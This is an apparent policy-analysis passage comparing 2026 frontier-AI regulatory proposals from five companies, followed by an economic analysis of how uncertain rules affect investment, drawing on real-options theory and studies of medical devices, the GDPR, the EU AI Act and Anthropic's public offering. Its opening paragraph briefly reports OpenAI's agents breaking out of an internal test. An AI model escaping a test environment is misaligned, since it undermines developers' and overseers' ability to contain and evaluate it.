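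Early access would help officials address some dangers that arise before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test. Officials who first saw a model after training would be too late to address those. But developers often add safeguards and further training late in development, so a partly trained model doesn't reliably show how safe the product will be. Meta doesn't mention external audits either.

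The argument about delay is weaker than it sounds. If American models are five months ahead of Chinese ones and each American model must wait a month for review, the lead in released products falls to four months. It doesn't fall further with each new model, because developers can work on the next one while officials examine the last. A month's review would eliminate the lead only if the lead were about a month.

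This example leaves out that a company loses a month of sales and of learning from users, which might slow its later work. Meta's argument is also stronger against Amodei's 60- to 90-day pause, because the pause would slow the research itself. Even then, a country could reasonably decide that the extra safety is worth losing part of the lead.

### The proposals compared

The table shows how each plan does on the five tests of predictability. A "pass" means only that a company could foresee what would happen, so a plan can score well while doing little for security.

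| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Partial. It lists grounds for action, but "significant risk" needs judgement. | Partial. CAISI would test for severe risks, but no stated result bars a release. | Pass. FARO would set standards for companies to certify against. | Partial. Two activities are off limits, but officials could act on others. | Not needed. Nobody has to approve a release. |
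| Named decision-maker | Partial. The roles are clear, but lawmakers would choose the agency. | Partial. CAISI tests, but nobody clearly decides. | Pass. Developers certify to FARO. | Partial. The government decides, through a body not yet chosen. | Pass. The company decides. |
| Time limit | Partial. Emergency measures can lapse, but the agency could lengthen the research pause. | Pass. The developer may go ahead if CAISI is late. | Pass. Self-certification involves no wait, and Hassabis's review lasts up to thirty days. | Unclear. The report's summary sets no deadline. | Pass. There is no wait. |
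| Reasons and appeal | Pass. Developers could go to court quickly. | Unclear. There may be no decision to appeal against. | Partial. Companies could respond to an audit before it became final. | Unclear. The summary promises the rule of law but no particular appeal. | Not needed for a release. |
| Durability | Partial. A statute would outlast an executive order, but Congress could change it. | Partial, for the same reason. | Partial. A body with its own funding might survive a change of president. | Partial. It also depends on a statute. | Fail. Cooperation could end when either side lost interest. |
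| Who could stop a release? | A court at the agency's request, or the government under Amodei's later plan. | Not settled. | No official under the June plan; perhaps the standards body under Hassabis's. | The federal government. | Only the company, unless officials used existing powers. |

Google's and Meta's proposals do well on predictability partly because they would require so little of a company on the day it releases a model, while Microsoft's does badly partly because Microsoft wants officials to be able to deal with dangers nobody has thought of yet.

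### What "predictable" means in each plan

The companies use similar language about clear rules but offer different kinds of certainty. The difference would matter if a finished model turned out to be extremely good at manipulating share prices and nobody had thought to include this in a published test.

Under Microsoft's plan, a company knows that the government will examine its model before release, but not what the government will decide. Amodei's November proposal works in much the same way, because officials could decide that the new danger was unacceptable.

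Google's June plan comes closer to settling the outcome in advance. Once the company has met the published standards, it can certify the model and release it, whatever else the model can do. Anthropic's June framework, in its most restrictive form, would have a similar effect. Share prices aren't among the four dangers it lists, so the agency couldn't act in this case until someone changed the list.

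Meta's proposal would provide a different kind of certainty, because officials would gain no new power to block anything. OpenAI's plan might provide the same kind, or it might become a fixed procedure if Congress gave CAISI the power to halt releases.

Microsoft's plan would leave officials the most discretion, because they could halt a model they considered too dangerous and extend their controls to activities the law hadn't named. Amodei's later plan would leave them the second most, because "unacceptable risk" is a broad standard and the agency could lengthen the research pause. Anthropic's June framework would leave them much less if lawmakers adopt all its limits. Google's plan would move some discretion from officials to FARO, whose board would include people from the industry.

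Meta's plan would still leave the government some discretion. It would not remove the export controls that the Commerce Department used in June, and officials might well use them again if they saw something frightening in a partly trained model. A company can rely on "no power to block" only if Congress also limits the government's existing powers.

### Do the proposals suit the companies?

Each company's plan partly fits its business. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race in September and had made a profit for two quarters in a row. It listed on the stock market in November. A slowdown that applies to everyone could help the leader stay ahead. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at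 an extraordinary rate.

On the other hand, the research pause would stop the leading company from using its best model to build the next one, which is one of the main benefits of leading. Anthropic has also begun to accept some of these burdens before being required to. Its enthusiasm for court review is easier to explain, since the government had shut down its models without it.

Anthropic also has unusual influence over the details. Its staff turned the framework into draft federal legislation after some congressional offices asked for it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). Amodei said he hadn't read the draft and that the team had gone beyond its task. This is unlikely to reassure critics who already suspect regulatory capture.

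OpenAI would benefit from a tester whose approval reassures customers and future shareholders but who may not be able to veto a release. Leaving this unclear is also risky for OpenAI, which has already had to delay GPT-5.6 after an informal request.

Google sells AI in many everyday products, and Walker wants to adapt existing laws to cover those products and reserve the new body for frontier AI. This would confine the new rules to a small part of Google's business. According to the critique in Tech Policy Press, Google is helping to decide which harms count as AI problems by dividing AI this way.

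A month's delay matters more to Meta's business than to the country. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a model delayed by a month may lose a good part of the time in which it can compete, unless rival models are delayed too.

Microsoft's position is the hardest to explain as self-interest. Clear rules might reassure its foreign customers, and if its models stayed behind the "true frontier", the compulsory tests would apply mainly to other developers. But Microsoft also wants cloud providers to check which customers are using AI models, which would create work for its cloud business. And a company that rents out computing power has little obvious reason to suggest that the most powerful computers might belong in a national laboratory.

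## Why would uncertain rules delay investment?

Brad Smith's complaint that businesses can't plan without rules draws on an old economic theory about investments that a company can't undo. If the company can put off such an investment and learn something useful in the meantime, it may be right to wait even though the project looks profitable today.

### The value of waiting

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) uses this idea to explain why investment swings so sharply between booms and slumps. Bernanke separates what a company can learn by waiting from what it can learn only after investing. He argues that a company should invest only if delay would cost it more than the value of what it would learn by waiting. That value is the chance that the news will show the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. The rule applies even to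 investors who enjoy risk.

Dixit and Pindyck (1994) developed the theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* through an analogy with financial options. A call option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Similarly, a company that could build a data centre can pay to build it now or wait and see what happens. Building uses up the option, so the company should count the option's value as part of the cost. In earlier work, Pindyck noted that because of this, in many cases a company should invest only if the project is worth at least twice what it costs.

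### A worked example

Suppose a company can spend $10 billion on a new model and the data centre to run it, and Congress will decide next year how to regulate the model. The project would be worth $16 billion under lenient rules and $6 billion under strict ones. The company thinks the two are equally likely, and it discounts future money at 10% a year.

| | Lenient rules | Strict rules | Average, in today's money |
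|---|---|---|---|
| Invest now | Gain $6 billion | Lose $4 billion | Gain $1 billion |
| Wait a year | Build, and gain $6 billion a year late | Don't build | Gain about $2.7 billion |

A company will wait, even though investing now is profitable on average, because it can then build only if the rules turn out to be lenient. Waiting gives it an even chance of gaining $6 billion next year. That gain would be worth $5.45 billion today, so an even chance of it is worth about $2.7 billion, which is more than the company can expect to gain by investing now.

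Waiting is also the better choice under Bernanke's rule. It costs the company about $90 million, because its average gain of $1 billion would come a year later, but it gives the company a 50% chance of avoiding a $4 billion loss. That chance is worth about $1.8 billion today.

The project is profitable on average once the chance of lenient rules exceeds 40%, but the company does better by waiting until that chance reaches 88%.

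Now suppose Congress decides today and chooses a rule that makes the project worth $10.5 billion. The company gains $500 million if it invests at once and slightly less if it waits, so it invests. The project is worth less than the $11 billion it averaged under the other two rules, but the company builds the data centre a year earlier. It is also certain to build, whereas under the uncertain rules there was an even chance that nobody would. A government can therefore be somewhat stricter and still get more investment if it settles the rules now.

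### Why the company may prefer uncertainty

The company in this example is better off not knowing the rules. Its opportunity is worth $2.7 billion under uncertainty and only $500 million under the certain rule. Even if a certain rule made the project worth the full $11 billion, the opportunity would be worth $1 billion. The company would prefer certainty only if Congress offered a rule that made the project worth more than about $12.7 billion.

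This happens because the company can abandon the project, so it gains if the rules are lenient and avoids the loss if they are strict. Predictability brings the investment forward but doesn't necessarily raise profit. Most of the benefit of earlier investment may go to other people, such as the builders who get the work and the customers who can use the model a year sooner. Whether the public gains overall also depends on what harm the project might do, which these figures don't include.

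It is then a little puzzling that AI companies so often ask for predictable rules. They may expect those rules to be lenient, in which case they are really asking for less strict rules. Or they may be unable to hold off investing until the rules are settled.

### Why the worst case matters most

A company that has already invested has no reason to regret it if the rules turn out to be lenient. Bernanke concludes that, apart from the cost of the delay itself, only the bad outcomes determine how much the company gains by waiting. In the example, the company would still wait even if lenient rules would make the project worth $40 billion instead of $16 billion. It would gain an average of $13 billion by investing now, but about $13.6 billion by waiting.

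A much smaller change to the strict rules would be enough. The company would invest immediately if they left the project worth $9.5 billion instead of $6 billion, even though it still wouldn't know which rules were coming. So a government can bring investment forward by ruling out the worst outcome, even if it can't yet settle the details. For example, it might promise that a company could keep selling its existing models if a new one failed a test. This would make the rules less strict as well as more predictable, so the public would give up some protection.

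Microsoft's plan might delay other companies' investment, because it doesn't specify what would lead officials to put computing power under stronger public control. Even if the chance of such control is small, the owner of a new data centre could lose a lot. Anthropic's June framework, with its four grounds and quick court review, would do more to limit the worst case.

### Why the timing of a decision matters

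Uncertainty gives a company a reason to wait only if the company expects to learn something fairly soon. If Congress were never going to clarify the rules, and the company would know no more next year than it does now, waiting a year would only delay the same average gain of $1 billion. The delayed gain would be worth about $910 million today, so the company would invest at once. Permanently vague rules may still do plenty of harm in other ways.

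Announcing that a decision is coming can therefore slow investment. Microsoft wants Congress to pass a law by the middle of 2027. A company that expects this to happen might sensibly postpone a large project until that summer, because it would lose less from a few months' delay than from a mistaken investment.

Much of the postponed investment may follow once the decision is made. Bernanke illustrates this with a country that imports energy and doesn't know how long a new cartel of energy exporters will last. Investors can build energy-intensive machines, which earn a high return if the cartel collapses and a low one if it survives, or energy-saving machines, which earn a middling return either way. Both kinds make money in every case, while idle funds earn nothing, so it seems that investors should always build something.

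A machine of the wrong kind ties up resources permanently. Suppose the cartel has a 50% chance of lasting another year and investors value next year's income at 90% of this year's. They will build nothing if the lowest of the three returns is less than about 82% of the middle one and the middle one is less than about 82% of the highest. The longer the cartel survives, the more confident investors become that it is permanent, and eventually they spend their accumulated funds on energy-saving machines all at once.

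Stokey (2016), in *Wait and See*, finds a similar pause and temporary boom when businesses wait for a single change in tax policy. A fall in AI investment during a long debate in Congress could therefore be partly postponement.

Companies can also learn what to expect by watching how officials decide individual cases. Bernanke compares an investor's beliefs to an urn of white and black marbles, where white means good news. Each new event adds a marble, and the share of white marbles is the investor's estimate of the chance of success. If that share is the same, the investor commits more money when the urn holds more marbles, because the next one will change the estimate less.

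If a minister has approved two of the last five models without giving reasons, a developer might put the chance of approval at 40%. One more approval would raise that estimate to 50%, so the developer has reason to wait for the next case. If the minister had approved twenty out of fifty, one more approval would raise the estimate only to about 41%. Officials with no published criteria can therefore become somewhat more predictable by deciding many cases consistently, but this could take years because there are few frontier models.

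### How much AI spending is irreversible?

The theory applies only to the extent that companies can't recover their money. A training run is the clearest case, because the developer can't recover the computing time and electricity it uses and has only the model to show for them. If officials forbid the release, the developer might still use the model internally or to help train a smaller one, unless the rules also restrict internal use, as Amodei proposes. But a run takes weeks or months, so if officials impose strict rules partway through, the developer can stop and lose only what it has already spent.

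Data centres are harder to stop halfway but easier to redirect. The owner can't move the building, its cooling system or its grid connection, but can switch the chips from training new models to running existing ones, or rent them to scientists and other businesses. Chips also lose value quickly as better ones appear, so a company loses a lot of money if it buys them early and leaves them idle while it waits for a decision. Researchers can change projects within days, and money that a company has budgeted but not spent is the easiest to redirect.

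A company would prefer to wait unless it could recover nearly all its money under strict rules. Suppose the company in the example could put its data centre to other uses if the rules were strict, making the project worth $8 billion instead of $6 billion. Investing now would be worth $2 billion, still less than the $2.7 billion from waiting.

Being able to resell equipment protects a firm less than it seems to. Bernanke points out that one firm can sell its machines to another, but the economy as a whole still has to hold them, so their price falls when bad news arrives. If Congress severely restricted the training of frontier models, every developer would have spare chips at the same time and few would want to buy them. Resale helps much more if some buyers don't regard the news as bad. A foreign company not subject to American rules might buy the chips if export controls allowed the sale.

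A company can also limit the damage by building in stages. Bernanke shows that when a project can be divided, the investor should keep adding to it until the expected gain from waiting equals the cost of waiting. A company facing uncertain rules may therefore build one of a data centre's four halls this year and postpone the other three, rather than abandon the site.

### What happens when a rival won't wait

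The case for waiting assumes that a company can delay without losing the opportunity. A frontier developer usually can't, because its rivals are close behind and customers who have built their products around a rival's model may be reluctant to switch.

Suppose a rival will take 70% of the gain if the company waits a year. Waiting is then worth 30% of $2.7 billion, or about $0.8 billion. Investing now is still worth $1 billion, so the company goes ahead despite the uncertainty. Investing now is the better choice whenever the rival would take more than about 63% of the gain.

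Grenadier (2002) studied a more general model in which several firms each decide when to invest, taking the others' plans into account. He found that competition "drastically erodes" the value of waiting, so firms invest in projects that are barely profitable. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* surveys this research and describes two simple ways to include rivals in a model. If a company can foresee their arrival, it can treat the lost business as a steady cost of waiting. If they may arrive at any moment, it faces the risk of a sudden fall in profit. Both approaches give the company a reason to invest earlier, but neither explains why the rivals invest when they do.

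The rivals' reasons for investing matter because these companies face the same uncertain rules. In the example, the company would still make more by waiting if it knew its rival would wait too. Each may invest only because it fears the other will, and both lose money if the rules then turn out to be strict. Uncertainty still does harm in a race, but it leads companies to make investments they later regret instead of postponing investment.

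Competition also helps explain why the companies ask for predictable rules. A company that can't wait because of its competitors gets little benefit from being able to abandon the project. If the company in the example has to invest now, its expected gain under the uncertain rule is $1 billion, the same as it would gain under a certain rule that made the project worth $11 billion. Its lenders and shareholders would probably prefer the certain rule, since they may worry more than the company does about an even chance of losing $4 billion.

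When the first company to try something bears the losses from finding out what officials will allow, its rivals may prefer to wait. Other developers learned from Anthropic's experience in June how the Commerce Department was prepared to use export law, without losing a product themselves. If every company hopes that another will test a new approval process, competition can lengthen the delay rather than shorten it.

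This suggests that uncertain rules are more likely to delay investment by businesses outside the race. A hospital considering rebuilding its records system around an American model can usually wait another year without losing patients to a competitor. The leading developers may keep spending while their customers hold back, which would eventually reduce the developers' income.

### When uncertainty speeds investment up

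Hassett and Metcalf (1999), in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, found that random changes in tax policy can delay investment or bring it forward, depending on how policy changes. When policy drifts continuously up and down, like a share price, more uncertainty delays investment and reduces the amount of capital that businesses build up. When policy stays the same for a while and then jumps, a greater chance of change can lead companies to invest sooner, and total investment can rise.

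Uncertainty can speed up investment rather than delay it when the rule in question is an investment tax credit, which lets a company deduct part of the cost of new equipment from its tax bill. A company receives the credit when it invests and keeps it even if the government later abolishes the scheme. If a generous credit might soon disappear, the company has a good reason to invest sooner.

Uncertainty about a policy can delay or hasten investment, depending on which change companies expect. Nagy and Kort (2018), in *The effects of possible policy withdrawal on investment timing and investment size*, summarise a model by Dixit and Pindyck in which a government can introduce or remove a tax credit. A company that hopes for a credit waits for it, and one that fears losing a credit invests sooner. In Dixit and Pindyck's numerical example, the delay from hoping for a credit was the larger effect.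 They drew the odd conclusion that a government wanting more investment should introduce a credit and promise to remove it soon, with almost no chance of restoring it, though they admitted that the credibility of this policy was "open to doubt". In Nagy and Kort's own model, a company hurrying to claim the credit also invests on a smaller scale.

A company must also be able to keep the favourable treatment after the policy changes. Nagy and Kort compare the tax credit with a subsidy that a company receives on each sale, which it could lose after investing. A small chance of losing this subsidy still encourages the company to invest early and collect it for a while. But if the company is very likely to lose the subsidy, it delays, because it doesn't want to be left selling at the lower, unsubsidised price.

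Most rules for frontier AI resemble the subsidy on sales more than the tax credit, because they affect what a developer can do with a model long after paying for it. But some laws exempt projects that already exist when the law takes effect, which is called grandfathering. To see how much grandfathering matters, suppose that the rules are lenient today and that the $10 billion project will cost only $9 billion next year because chips are getting cheaper. If the company knew the rules would stay lenient, it would wait. Building next year would bring a gain of $7 billion, worth about $6.4 billion today, while building now would bring only $6 billion.

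If there is also a 50% chance that Congress will impose strict rules next year, but only on projects not yet built, waiting is worth about $3.2 billion, because the company would give up the project under strict rules. Building now is still worth $6 billion, so the company builds now. Any chance of strict rules above about 6% would lead it to build now. But if the rules applied to existing projects too, building now would be worth only $1 billion on average, and the company would wait.

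In June, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic models that were already on sale. But a ban can't undo the release of open weights, so developers who expect a ban on future releases have a reason to publish sooner, perhaps before they have finished testing.

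## Does the evidence show that predictable rules raise investment?

In theory, unsettled rules can delay an investment, bring it forward or make no difference. The ideal study would compare companies that face equally strict rules but differ in how well they can predict them. But new laws usually change both how strict the rules are and how predictable they are, so most studies measure the combined effect.

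### The first medical device of its kind

Research on medical devices comes closest to the ideal. An American company can't sell a high-risk device, such as a coronary stent, until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared the first company to bring a new type of device to market with the companies that followed it, using approvals from 1977 to 2007. The pioneers spent 34% longer in the approval process, an extra 7.2 months. Stern roughly estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

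Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. The bigger problem was unfamiliarity with the procedure, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* explains, in discussing Stern's work, that without guidance a company may not know what to put in its application, or in what form. For example, the first maker of a new heart pump might have to guess whether officials will want a clinical trial lasting one year or three, while the next maker can look at what worked.

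The pioneer and its followers deal with the same regulator under the same law, so the comparison holds strictness roughly constant. It is therefore fairly good evidence about predictability, although officials may also be stricter with the first product than with later ones.

The main weakness is that Stern measured delay, not investment. A costly delay should discourage companies from going first, but the evidence that it does is weaker. Fierce Biotech reported in *Device industry suffers from first-mover disadvantage due to FDA regs* that smaller private companies made 14% of the follow-on devices but only 7% of the pioneering ones, a gap that could have other causes. Stern's result also may not apply to other products, since earlier studies of drugs found that pioneers had an advantage with regulators.

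If frontier AI is more like medical devices than drugs, going first would hurt a developer badly. Its rivals are rarely more than a few months behind, so an extra seven months in review could erase its lead.

Strictness matters for medical devices too. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied occasions when the FDA eased its rules for some established types of device but not for others. Companies then developed more and better technologies of the types with eased rules, and more firms entered those markets. But officials presumably chose types they already understood and thought fairly safe, and these may have had better prospects anyway. Few people would describe the newest AI models as well understood and fairly safe.

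Even a foreseeable delay may reduce investment. A patent's term starts when the company files for it, so a longer assessment leaves less time to sell a medical device under protection, whether or not the company can predict the approval date. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 economic model of the European Union's device rules, in which three extra years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13%. This figure is calculated from assumptions about how companies behave, rather than observed.

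### American venture capital after Europe's privacy law

The EU passed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018. The law restricts how companies collect, use and store personal data, and sets large penalties for violations.

In *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (NBER, 2025), Jia, Jin, Leccese and Wagman studied how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected venture capital, the money that specialist funds invest in young companies. Their data covered 97,717 deals in the United States and 24 EU countries between 2014 and 2019. After enforcement began, the monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to US deals, and the amount invested fell by 13%. They estimated the loss at about $1.6 billion a year. New companies and those that depended on data were affected most.

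The researchers found no statistically significant fall in EU deals by European investors. If the cost of complying with the GDPR's new duties fully explained the fall in American investment, Europeans should have lost interest in the same start-ups. The Americans may have been less sure what the law required or how officials would enforce it, even though the text had been public for two years. The study may therefore capture the effect of uncertainty as well as strictness.

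Consistent with this explanation, American investors then joined more deals as junior partners of European investors, who knew the local rules. The average distance between a lead investor's headquarters and the European start-up also fell by 14%. Investors may have wanted companies they could check on more easily, though a fall in American-led deals would shorten the average anyway. The pullback weakened over time, perhaps because investors were learning, but start-ups may also have found cheaper ways to comply.

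The weakness is the comparison with US deals. If American start-ups became more attractive around 2018 for some unrelated reason, American funds would have kept more of their money at home, and the gap would look like an effect of the GDPR. European investors with fewer contacts in the United States might not have moved their money there. Two of the four authors, Jia and Wagman, also acknowledged support from the Data Catalyst Institute.

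### Share prices and the EU AI Act

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund paper, is an event study of the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. An event study compares the change in a company's share price around an announcement with the change that would normally be expected. If the market rises by 1% and a company that usually moves with it rises by 3%, the researcher attributes the other 2 percentage points to the news.

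Companies did better on the announcement if they had a large presence in the EU and were also hiring AI staff quickly. The paper attributes this to "jurisdictional capital", meaning experience with a place's regulation that helps a company deal with new rules there. The effect was stronger for companies with compliance experience and for uses of AI that the proposal classed as high-risk. Company size and lobbying didn't explain the effect.

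This suggests that the same published rule can be more predictable for one company than another. A firm that has spent ten years dealing with European regulators has a better idea of what they will mean by a vague phrase. The American venture investors may have lacked that kind of experience.

The study still can't separate predictability from strictness, because the proposal made it clearer what the future rules would be and also showed that they would be demanding. Its main weakness here is that share prices reflect expected profit, not investment. Shareholders may have thought the Act would keep less experienced rivals out of Europe, in which case the experienced companies could gain while the industry as a whole invested less. In the study, these companies also earned a growing share of their revenue in the EU when their peers had less of a presence there, which is consistent with that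 explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Patents under three European laws

In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) concluded that European rules hadn't suppressed innovation. They used a database of 4.7 million European Patent Office applications to compare patenting before and after the GDPR, the AI Act proposal and the European Green Deal, a package of climate policies announced in 2019.

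The table shows how much average yearly patenting grew in the technologies each policy affected. The last two columns count only patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three, which the authors use as a sign of quality.

| Policy and technology | EU, all patents | US, all patents | EU, "high quality" | US, "high quality" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: privacy | 22.6% | 47.4% | 70.9% | 44.2% |
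| Green Deal: climate | 20.2% | 3.2% | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| AI Act proposal: core AI | 97.9% | 78.6% | 126.7% | 104.9% |

European patenting never fell, and it grew more slowly than American patenting only in the case of privacy. Even in that case, the EU scored higher on the paper's measure of quality. That measure is questionable because it counts a patent shared by a French firm and a German firm, but not one shared by firms in California and Texas.

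The AI comparison is the weakest of the three. Its "after" period covers only 2021, three years before the EU adopted the Act, and companies had probably done much of the research behind those applications before the Commission published its proposal. The figures therefore provide very little evidence of how the Act affects innovation now that it is law.

The paper also compared the EU with a weighted mixture of other countries that had followed a similar path before each policy. By this method, the GDPR reduced privacy patenting by 4.6 percentage points and the AI proposal raised AI patenting by 3.8 points, but neither result was statistically significant. For the Green Deal, no mixture of countries resembled the EU closely enough for a good comparison.

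Government money also complicates the evidence, because the EU accompanied the Green Deal and the AI Act with large subsidies and research programmes. The authors admit that they can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the funding. The GDPR had no such programme, so it is the best of their three cases for studying regulation alone, and it is also the one where the EU did worse on the simple count.

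A separate analysis of 33 countries between 2005 and 2023 examined why the EU spends a smaller share of its income on research than the United States. Strictness of regulation accounted for about 2% of the gap, and the true figure could easily be zero. Fragmented capital markets, a smaller high-tech sector and lower public research spending mattered far more. But the index used in the analysis covers the regulation of product markets in general, not rules for digital technology, and it doesn't measure predictability.

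One of their results does bear on predictability. They counted the official policy documents on each technology, such as strategies and white papers, and found that AI patenting followed the growing number of documents more closely than it followed the AI Act proposal. They infer that companies responded to years of signals about where policy was heading. But both the documents and the patents multiplied during a boom in machine learning. Neither of the two technical breakthroughs they tested for explained the pattern, but officials may still have been writing about AI because companies were inventing so much of it.

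### Why the results seem to conflict

American investors pulled back from Europe after the GDPR, yet privacy patenting there kept growing. Both can be true because the studies make different comparisons, and during a boom a rule can slow an industry considerably without making it shrink. Jia and colleagues compared EU deals with US deals, while Tomić and Dragičević put much of their emphasis on the absence of an absolute decline in patenting. When Tomić and Dragičević compared Europe with the United States, European privacy patenting also fell behind, at least before they filtered for quality.

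The studies also covered different businesses. A 21% fall in deals led by American funds would hurt a start-up with no other backers, but it might hardly affect the patent count if large, established companies file most of the patents. Start-ups could also replace some of the American money with deals led by European investors.

A rule can raise some companies' share prices even if it reduces total investment, because those companies may take business from competitors. None of the European studies compared total investment in the regulated industry under predictable and unpredictable versions of the same rule, so even together they can't establish whether predictable rules raise investment.

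Together, the studies support the narrower claim that unfamiliar rules hurt the companies and investors who know least about them, and that some of the harm fades with experience. Stern's result is the best evidence that clearer instructions would help, because strictness differed least in that comparison. The evidence that predictable rules increase total investment is much weaker.

### Three trillion dollars under unsettled rules

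Frontier AI looks like a counterexample. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026). The total includes data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to thirty years, as well as some items unrelated to AI. At the time, no US law specified when the government could block a model.

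Anthropic, the company with the most direct experience of unpredictable rules, has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Competition probably explains much of this. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. A company that believes this can't easily wait a year for Congress to act.

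The $3 trillion is also weak evidence about spending that depends on approval for a particular model, since data centres have other uses. And the companies may have expected lenient rules, even if they couldn't predict the details, so their spending doesn't show how companies would behave if they expected strict rules but were unsure of the details.

### Anthropic's public offering

Anthropic confidentially submitted draft documents for its share sale on 1 June, eleven days before the Commerce Department's directive. Investors were already concerned about federal policy. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that President Trump hadn't yet issued his order on AI, which might have required developers to share models with officials before release.

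The directive came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Semafor observed that it is hard to sell shares in a company worth nearly $1 trillion when one of its main products is off the market, and that the planned sale added to the pressure on Anthropic in its talks with officials. A government that can act without warning has more leverage over a company that is about to sell shares.

Anthropic had no stock market price in June, but people were trading futures tied to its value on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. These fell by about 4% in the first few minutes after the news, Oninvest reported, and had more than recovered within days. By then an Anthropic executive had said that the restrictions might end soon, so the recovery doesn't show that traders thought a long ban would be harmless. Hyperliquid was also an unusual market, and its prices may not reflect what pension funds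 and other large investors thought.

FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) describes the risk in more detail, although it is one forecaster's judgement. The central estimate of Anthropic's value ninety days after listing rose slightly, from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion, for reasons unrelated to the ban. But the bottom of the likely range fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, and the chance of a listing before late May 2027 dropped from about 88% to 78%. After Commerce lifted the controls, the bottom of the range recovered to about $720 billion.

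In this forecast, the ban made the bad outcomes worse without changing the most likely one. In the theory of waiting, the bad outcomes are what give a company or investor a reason to hold back.

Few investors held back. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), less than five months after the controls ended. The price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and nearly all of it went to the company. The shares opened 34% above the offer price the next day, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

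This is strong evidence that one episode of unpredictable regulation didn't cut Anthropic off from capital, but investors may still have paid less because of the risk. If the chance of another shutdown had lowered the company's value by 5%, the loss would have been about $80 billion, roughly as much as the sale raised. Nobody could see that discount in the price, because nobody knows what investors would have paid for the same company under clearer rules.

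### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must file before it first sells shares to the public, was released on 26 October. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). That section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Much of the section concerns dangers other than regulation, including what the models themselves might do.

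Several of the warnings are about officials acting unpredictably:

- Commerce could restrict Anthropic's models again, as it had in June. The company warned of "significant reputational harm" however such a case ended, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).
- Officials could treat Anthropic worse than its competitors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes a passage on "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company thought it might face investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas, partly because of its public positions on AI safety.
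- The dispute with the Pentagon could go on hurting sales. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August over its label as a supply-chain risk, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. Nolan reports the company's warning that customers might delay purchases, give them up or demand extra protection in their contracts.

The possibility of selective enforcement is the clearest example of how regulation can be unpredictable without becoming stricter or more lenient. Anthropic could comply with every published rule and still not know whether officials would pursue it for something they overlooked at another company. A new statute would help only if it made officials apply the same standard to everyone.

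Other warnings are about strictness. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) notes Anthropic's concern that tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster. Even perfectly predictable rules would not solve that problem. Anthropic also listed the White House's framework for models before deployment, an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, and possible antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. Each of these could affect what the company has to do and how well it can plan.

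Risk factors are weak evidence of how likely the risks are. Companies routinely warn that policy changes could hurt them, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out. Shareholders may sue a company that leaves out a risk that later hurts it, so its lawyers have good reason to write a long list. The warnings about export controls and the Pentagon deserve more weight than most, because they describe events that had already happened.

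### What analysts said about regulatory risk

Technology analysts were more alarmed in June than investors were in November. David Linthicum, who has long covered cloud computing, told Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, that the regulatory risk was obvious and that anyone betting on these companies should have expected the government to intervene. He thought this approach would have a "chilling effect" on research. OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue, and foreign customers might look for suppliers at home.

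Linthicum's argument depends on companies choosing to hold back, and there is little sign so far that the leading developers did. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general release less than a month later, after a delay the government had requested. Linthicum also expected Anthropic and the administration to settle their dispute within 48 hours and clash again six weeks later, but the controls lasted eighteen days. His point about foreign customers is more plausible, since they aren't competing to develop frontier AI and can more easily wait.

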